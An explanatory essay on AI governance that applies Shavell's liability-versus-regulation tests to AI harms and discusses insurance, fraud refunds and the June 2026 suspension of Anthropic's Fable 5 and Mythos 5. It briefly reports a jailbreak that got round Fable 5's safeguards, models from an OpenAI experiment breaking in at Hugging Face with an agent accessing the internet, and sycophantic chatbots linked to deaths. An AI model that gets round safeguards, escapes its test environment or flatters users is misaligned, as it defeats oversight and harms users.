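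One budget can be larger than another without having taken money from it. Donors who care about extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic research or malaria nets rather than audits of welfare software. Diversion is more plausible within an institution that has a fixed budget, such as a regulator that moves its few machine-learning specialists from discrimination cases to frontier models. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

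### Two research communities

Researchers seldom discuss the trade-off. Work on AI's harms has developed in two fields, *AI ethics*, which mostly studies bias, unfair treatment and other effects of systems in use, and *AI safety*, which mostly studies how capable systems could fail, escape control or help attackers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They took the ethics papers from that field's two main conferences, and the safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

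A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Papers that scored below 3 on both counted as disengaged, and 95.4% did. The remaining 163 fell into three groups:

- 72 combined ideas from both fields without engaging with their disagreements.
- 59 did both, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "critical bridging".
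- 32 engaged with the other field mainly to reject its approach.

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach, but few in either field did so (1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers). About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field.

The 95.4% reflects less hostility than it might seem to, because a paper on the internal circuits of a language model has no particular reason to discuss welfare policy, and specialists in most sciences ignore each other's disputes. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, agreement was only moderate at first (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores.

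The two fields share problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. They overlap most directly on the question of whose values an AI system should follow, where some papers combine safety methods with ethical questions and others reject the attempt. They hardly overlap on technical reliability. About a fifth of the disengaged papers covered how to make systems robust to errors and attacks, but none of the 59 bridging papers did, even though a welfare agency's software needs that protection as much as a frontier model does.

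## How to choose rules that put the cost on those who cause it

A government has two main ways to put the cost of a harm on whoever causes it. *Liability* makes the injurer pay the victim afterwards, and *regulation* makes the injurer take precautions beforehand. Liability has two common forms. Under *strict liability*, the injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

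### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four things that decide which approach works better. They come from Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which appeared in a journal the following year:

1. Who knows more about the risk? If the company knows more than the regulator, liability has an advantage, because the company can choose its own precautions and the regulator might require the wrong ones.
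2. Can the injurer pay for all the harm? If it can't, liability gives it too little reason to be careful.
3. Would the injurer escape a lawsuit, for instance because victims don't know who harmed them? If so, liability is again too weak.
4. What does each system cost to run?

On the fourth test, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that legal and other costs average a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But a liability system mostly costs money after something goes wrong, while a regulator has to check careful companies too. Suppose a regulator inspects 1,000 companies at $10,000 each, for a total of $10 million. If only five of them would otherwise harm someone, and each would owe $500,000, lawsuits would cost about $2.5 million to run, at a dollar for every dollar paid to victims.

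Shavell concluded in 1983 that societies mostly choose sensibly between liability and regulation, leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. His *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) adds that using both is generally better than using either alone. Regulators know too little about the risk, and injurers can't always pay or may never be sued, so each system makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

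### The tests applied to each kind of harm

The entries below are judgements based on the evidence about each harm.

| Harm | Who knows the risk best? | Can the injurer pay? | Would it escape a lawsuit? | Cost of lawsuits | Most suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful automated decisions | The deployer, if it checks its errors | Usually | Often, because victims don't know software was involved | High compared with each loss | Notice and audits, backed by group lawsuits |
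| Fewer jobs for beginners | Nobody | Yes, but it has usually broken no law | Yes | No case to bring | Taxes and public spending |
| Fraud | Banks, for suspicious payments | The fraudster seldom, a bank yes | The fraudster nearly always | Low if refunds follow a fixed rule | Liability for firms that can stop payments |
| Sexual deepfakes | Developers and platforms | The user seldom, a platform yes | The user often | High, and painful for victims | Tests before release and fast removal |
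| Catastrophe | The developer | No | Possibly not | Enormous | Regulation, backed by liability |

Wrongful decisions fail the third test most clearly. Shavell's remedy for injurers who often escape liability is to raise damages. If a victim's loss is *h* and the injurer pays in only a share *q* of cases, damages of *h*/*q* make the injurer's expected payment equal to the harm. In the hypothetical benefits agency, 40% of wrongly flagged people appealed, so damages would have to be 2.5 times the loss, or $10,000 for a $4,000 debt. This works better against a lender or employer than against a welfare agency, which can pass the cost to taxpayers. Requiring notice is also simpler than raising damages, because it increases *q* directly.

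Individual lawsuits also don't deter errors that cause small losses. A claimant won't spend $5,000 on a lawyer to recover $4,000, so the agency has no reason to spend the $40 that would prevent the error. Group lawsuits help because thousands of people can share the legal costs.

Liability works fairly well for some chatbot injuries. The United Nations panel reports a link between sycophantic chatbots, which reinforce users' beliefs, accurate or not, and severe mental health incidents, including deaths. A bereaved family can usually identify the developer, the developer can pay, and the chat logs may survive. Proving that the conversation contributed to the death is harder.

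For catastrophic risk, the tests for choosing between liability and regulation conflict. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability, but they couldn't pay for a disaster, which favours regulation. According to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Rules that require developers to give regulators information, such as incident reporting, are therefore a sensible place to start.

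### Why liability fails for disasters

Economists call an injurer *judgment proof* if they can't pay everything they owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person has no more financial reason to be careful than if the harm were only $30,000.

Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and its model could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If a safeguard cuts the probability by 0.1 percentage points, the developer's expected payments fall by $50 million (0.001 × $50 billion), while society's expected loss falls by $1 billion (0.001 × $1 trillion). The developer has no financial reason to buy the safeguard if it costs $300 million, even though the safeguard is worth more than three times that to society. A $10 trillion disaster would also cost the developer no more than a $1 trillion one.

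Shavell points out that a negligence rule reduces this problem. Suppose the risk is 1% without the safeguard and 0.9% with it, and courts treat leaving it out as negligent. The developer's expected payment without the safeguard is $500 million (1% of $50 billion). The safeguard costs $300 million, and a developer that has it owes nothing if the disaster still happens, so the developer buys it.

This depends on a court knowing which safeguard to expect. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that courts tend to compare a company's conduct with the best practices in its industry. Leaving out a safeguard that no developer uses may therefore not count as negligent. The negligence rule also leaves the public with the remaining 0.9% risk, an expected loss of $9 billion, so developers may still release too many dangerous models.

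Liability also does little to encourage shared safety research. A developer that pays for a better way to control models can't keep the whole benefit, because competitors can copy the method. A post published by the Institute for Law & AI makes this point even though its author wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay extra for smaller accidents that indicate a risk of disaster. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* presents the case for using punitive damages this way, because ordinary damages lose their effect once the harm exceeds a company's assets and insurance.

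Suppose one near miss in 10,000 turns into the $1 trillion disaster. Each near miss then carries an expected loss of $100 million, but the developer with $50 billion would expect to pay only $5 million of it. A court could add the missing $95 million to the damages whenever a near miss injures someone. If a safeguard prevented five near misses a year, the developer would save $500 million, the same amount society would gain.

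The award depends on the probability of 1 in 10,000, which is hard to establish. A jury that put it at 1 in 1,000 would award $950 million, and one that put it at 1 in 100,000 would award $9.5 million. No defensible figure exists even for the test incidents of 2026.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), a paper by Cristian Trout, raises further objections. American courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and this use might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout also doubts that such awards would make developers more careful, because they would be an indirect and noisy signal of which risks to reduce. Large awards would also give developers a reason to hide near misses, so the proposal needs a reporting duty with heavy penalties for concealment.

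### Compulsory insurance

A second proposal would require developers to insure against disasters. Little such cover exists, according to Trout's 2025 article. Ordinary policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Even the largest companies seem unable to buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total, which would pay for 2% of a $1 trillion disaster.

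Trout compares two ways to design the requirement:

| | Weaker design | Stronger design |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Insurance from a company's own subsidiary | Allowed | Forbidden |

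Without the ban on subsidiaries, the largest technology companies could insure themselves, and no outsider would inspect them. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million. Developers would then have to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government could force insurers to pool the risk. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, although it didn't fund the research.

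Even the stronger design would do little to close the gap between $50 billion and $1 trillion, and a developer with $50 billion can already pay a $2 billion claim without insurance. Insurance can still help by turning an uncertain future loss into a bill that the developer pays now, which is useful if the companies that race ahead are the ones that most underestimate the danger. It also gives the insurer a financial reason to inspect developers.

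Compulsory insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer can't tell how much care it takes. In Shavell's example, a power company with $200 million in assets must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If extra inspections or staff training wouldn't lower its premium, the company may do less of both than it would with its own $200 million at risk.

Cyber insurance has tested how well insurers can judge such things. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers in the 2010s with making a second proof of identity a standard security measure. Yet in 2024 criminals hacked Change Healthcare through a system that didn't require one. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to price the risk of individual AI companies. Trout agrees that this is difficult but replies that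 insurers can refuse to cover companies without basic protections, and that even a crude price based on a company's size would discourage reckless growth.

Insurance also depends on liability. The Institute for Law & AI argues in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause. A developer that doesn't have to compensate victims has no liability to insure, however dangerous its models are.

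### Pooled cover on the nuclear model

The nuclear industry combines liability with compulsory insurance. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes similar rules for AI events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, even if it had been careful. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool with a monopoly on some compulsory coverage, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Plant operators also own a mutual insurer, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects its members and has real power over them. It once got a power company's chief executive removed by showing the company's board and the government regulator warnings that managers had ignored.

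The limit on liability is the most controversial part. Trout argues that a limit well above what developers could pay takes little from victims, and that raising it much beyond about $200 billion probably wouldn't make anyone more careful. But if a disaster caused $1 trillion in losses, a $200 billion limit would leave others to bear $800 billion. Governments would probably pay much of that, as happened after Fukushima.

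Holding only the developer liable avoids lawsuits over who was responsible, and researchers often find that developers can prevent harm most cheaply, especially as systems become more autonomous. But it would also let a hospital or power company ignore the developer's safety instructions and owe its victims nothing. A better rule would let the developer recover some of the damages it pays from a deployer that was clearly reckless.

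The comparison with nuclear power also has limits, because an inspector can spend years learning about one reactor design, while the abilities of AI models change within months. Trout's later review of cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism found that insurers price known risks fairly well but fail badly with risks they haven't thought of.

For losses that no insurer will cover, Trout suggests that the government act as insurer and charge developers premiums based on their risk. The premiums would work like a tax on risk that the government could collect before any disaster. The government would still need to measure each developer's risk, and no premium could compensate anyone for human extinction.

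### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies from 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, so an injured person's rights may depend on her country's progress in doing so. Product liability mainly deals with injury and damaged property, so it fits a faulty medical program better than a wrongly refused benefit.

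A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, aimed to give people harmed by AI "the same level of protection as persons harmed by other technologies". The European Commission withdrew it, and according to Tech Policy Press the European Parliament chose not to challenge the decision.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) observes that research and regulation have concentrated on prevention, through tools such as impact assessments and audits. California made a similar choice. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that the vetoed SB 1047 addressed companies' liability for harm, while SB 53 doesn't focus on liability and caps penalties at $1 million. Such a penalty can make a company file a report, but it is too small to make the developer in the example buy a $300 million safeguard.

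American courts will settle many questions about AI liability slowly, and *Mobley v. Workday*, the case about hiring software, is still undecided. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball notes that most injury cases are dismissed or settled, so few produce public findings or precedents. He adds that uncertainty about liability caused a panic in the insurance market in the 1980s, when vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns couldn't afford cover or couldn't get it.

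Insurance for AI is changing faster than the law. Brokers told Trout in 2025 that existing policies would probably cover most AI losses seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots. But Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. Start-ups including Armilla AI and Testudo have begun to help price AI risk or offer specialized cover, according to a post written by an employee of a competitor and published by the Institute for Law & AI.

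Stricter liability would also cost the people it protects. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues, in an abstract that LexBlog reprints, that companies pass the cost of liability insurance on through prices. Victims may already have health insurance that covers the same injury, in which case they pay for cover twice. They gain from strict liability only if the added safety is worth more than the extra premiums.

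### Britain's refund rule as a test

Britain makes the sending and receiving banks share the cost of refunding fraud victims. This is a test of what happens when a law moves a loss to a party that can prevent it. The rule does well on Shavell's criteria because banks can see suspicious payments, they can afford the refunds, and a victim always knows which bank to ask. A fixed rule also avoids most of the cost of going to court.

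At the 65% refund rate that Frontier Economics found, each of the two banks bears about a third of a typical loss. A safeguard that costs the receiving bank £1 million now pays for itself if it prevents about £3 million of fraud. The victim bears the remaining 35%, so she has some reason to be careful. If refunds made customers careless, the effect was too small to stop fraud from falling.

If the rule caused the whole £73 million fall in yearly fraud, it produced a net gain of £17–29 million a year after the banks' extra costs, without counting the distress it prevented. To break even, it must have caused at least 60–77% of the fall, depending on the cost estimate. A regulator trying something similar elsewhere should introduce it in stages, so that researchers have the comparison group that Britain lacked.

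The rule puts the cost on firms that can stop a payment rather than on those who cause the fraud. The company that supplied the cloned voice pays nothing, so it has no new reason to check whether the speaker consented. A government could make such companies pay part of the refund, but only if someone could identify which tool was used. For voice cloning, requiring the consent check directly is probably easier.

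### When a rule against one harm makes another worse

Rules about access to AI models create the sharpest conflicts. A university in Malawi can adapt an open-weight model to local languages without asking an American or Chinese company for permission. The United Nations panel warns that most countries otherwise depend on systems they can't build, inspect or fully adapt. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls for "responsible openness" and fair access to computing power. But a criminal can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor it.

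Liability is a poor way to handle this conflict. Suppose an open-weight model would bring its users benefits worth $500 million and cause $100 million of harm, while its developer would earn only $20 million from related services. Society would gain $400 million from the release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $80 million, so it wouldn't release the model. Because it gives the model away, it can't charge users for the expected harm as a company that sells access can. Testing models for dangerous abilities before release is a better tool here.

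Restricting access has the opposite drawback, because licences and compulsory insurance favour companies that can spread the expense over large revenues. Trout expected smaller policies to cost 6–10% of the amount insured. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, more than the roughly $100 million of annual revenue that the Canadian developer Cohere had in May 2025. Trout would therefore apply the requirement only to frontier developers, or adjust the cover to a company's size. Even so, if only a few companies are licensed, they could gain the kind of power that the United Nations panel fears might undermine democratic accountability.

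| Rule | Harm it reduces | Harm it can worsen | Way to reduce the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free release of model weights | Unequal access and dependence on a few companies | Misuse that nobody can monitor | Tests for dangerous abilities before release |
| Licences or compulsory insurance | Catastrophic risk | Concentrated power | A threshold that exempts less capable models |
| Limits on access by nationality | Misuse from abroad | Inequality between countries | Published criteria, time limits and appeals |
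| Refunds by banks | Victims' losses from fraud | Delays for honest customers | Delays only for unusual payments |
| Safety tests in every language | Unsafe answers in smaller languages | Withdrawal from small markets | Publicly funded tests that developers can share |

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could restrict a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June the company received an order under export control rules to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, it switched off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

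The letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbreak was used to find a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without one. Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before release without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly, though it doubted that any model could resist every attempt.

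The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day, 19 days after the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The order excluded only foreign nationals, about 96% of the world's population, but American customers lost both models too. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which could have kept some of the people able to fix the problem from working on it. It also covered the British staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. Companies that used the models to find and repair flaws in their software had to switch to something weaker or wait.

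Attackers may have lost less, because if Anthropic was right about the other public models, they could have used one of those to look for the flaws. But Anthropic had a strong interest in getting its products back, and the government may have had evidence that it didn't publish. Nobody seems to have estimated the losses the suspension caused or the harm it prevented. An economist would need to know what customers in each country had been using the models for, and how many found a good substitute.

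The suspension was at least reversible, so if the order was mistaken, users would have lost 19 days of access. It also took effect immediately, whereas an order against an open-weight model would not have affected copies that people had already downloaded. This is a safety advantage of models that run only on a developer's computers, but it also gives the developer's home government great power over users abroad.

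Domino and Weedon point out that officials provided no clear process or standard of evidence. A law could require written reasons, an expiry date and a quick appeal, and could exempt safety researchers and people who defend computer systems. Those conditions would still have allowed an emergency suspension on 12 June, but officials would have had to justify keeping it in place. After the episode, Anthropic published a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is and a programme for reporting new ones, which could help the two sides agree on the facts next time.

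### Measures that serve several aims

*Incident reporting* helps with all four of Shavell's tests. It gives regulators knowledge they lack, helps victims learn whom to sue, helps insurers set prices and costs little compared with inspecting everyone. A disclosure law seems to have reduced injuries in American mines, though it covered records that were already public. Reporting AI incidents depends more on companies being honest about events that only they can see.

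A duty to report should include near misses. Domino and Weedon report that OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed a warning sign in May, before its models' break-in at Hugging Face became public. The team saw an agent from the same experiment accessing the internet. If OpenAI had been required to report this promptly, a regulator could have asked whether the test environment was secure. The reporting threshold has to be fairly low to catch such events, so officials will also receive many unimportant reports.

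*Independent audits* can find both a hiring program that rejects older applicants and a weak safeguard in a frontier model. The evidence for them is mixed. Public audits seem to have improved face-recognition programs, but New York City's hiring law produced few audits. This is probably because researchers chose which face-recognition companies to audit, while New York lets employers decide whether the law covers them. An auditor also needs enough access to check a company's claims and the right to publish what it finds. METR had no guaranteed right to publish its review of Anthropic's risk report.

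*Compensation funds* pay victims when whoever harmed them is unknown, bankrupt or abroad. Many places have one for people injured by uninsured drivers, and a similar fund could help victims of fraud or deepfakes. Such funds can pay quickly because nobody has to win a lawsuit first. They prevent harm only if companies that create more risk pay more into them. Trout cites the American oil spill fund, funded mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel, as a kind of insurance that gives companies no reason to be careful.

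The same problem would arise if ten AI developers each paid $10 million a year into a fund. A developer that reduced its expected harm from $10 million to $2 million would save society $8 million but still pay the full $10 million. If the fund charged each developer for its expected harm, that developer's payment would fall by $8 million. Regulators can't measure expected harm that precisely, but they could begin with a charge that rises after each reported incident and falls after a good independent audit. They would have to charge far more for hidden incidents than for reported ones, or developers would have a reason to hide them.
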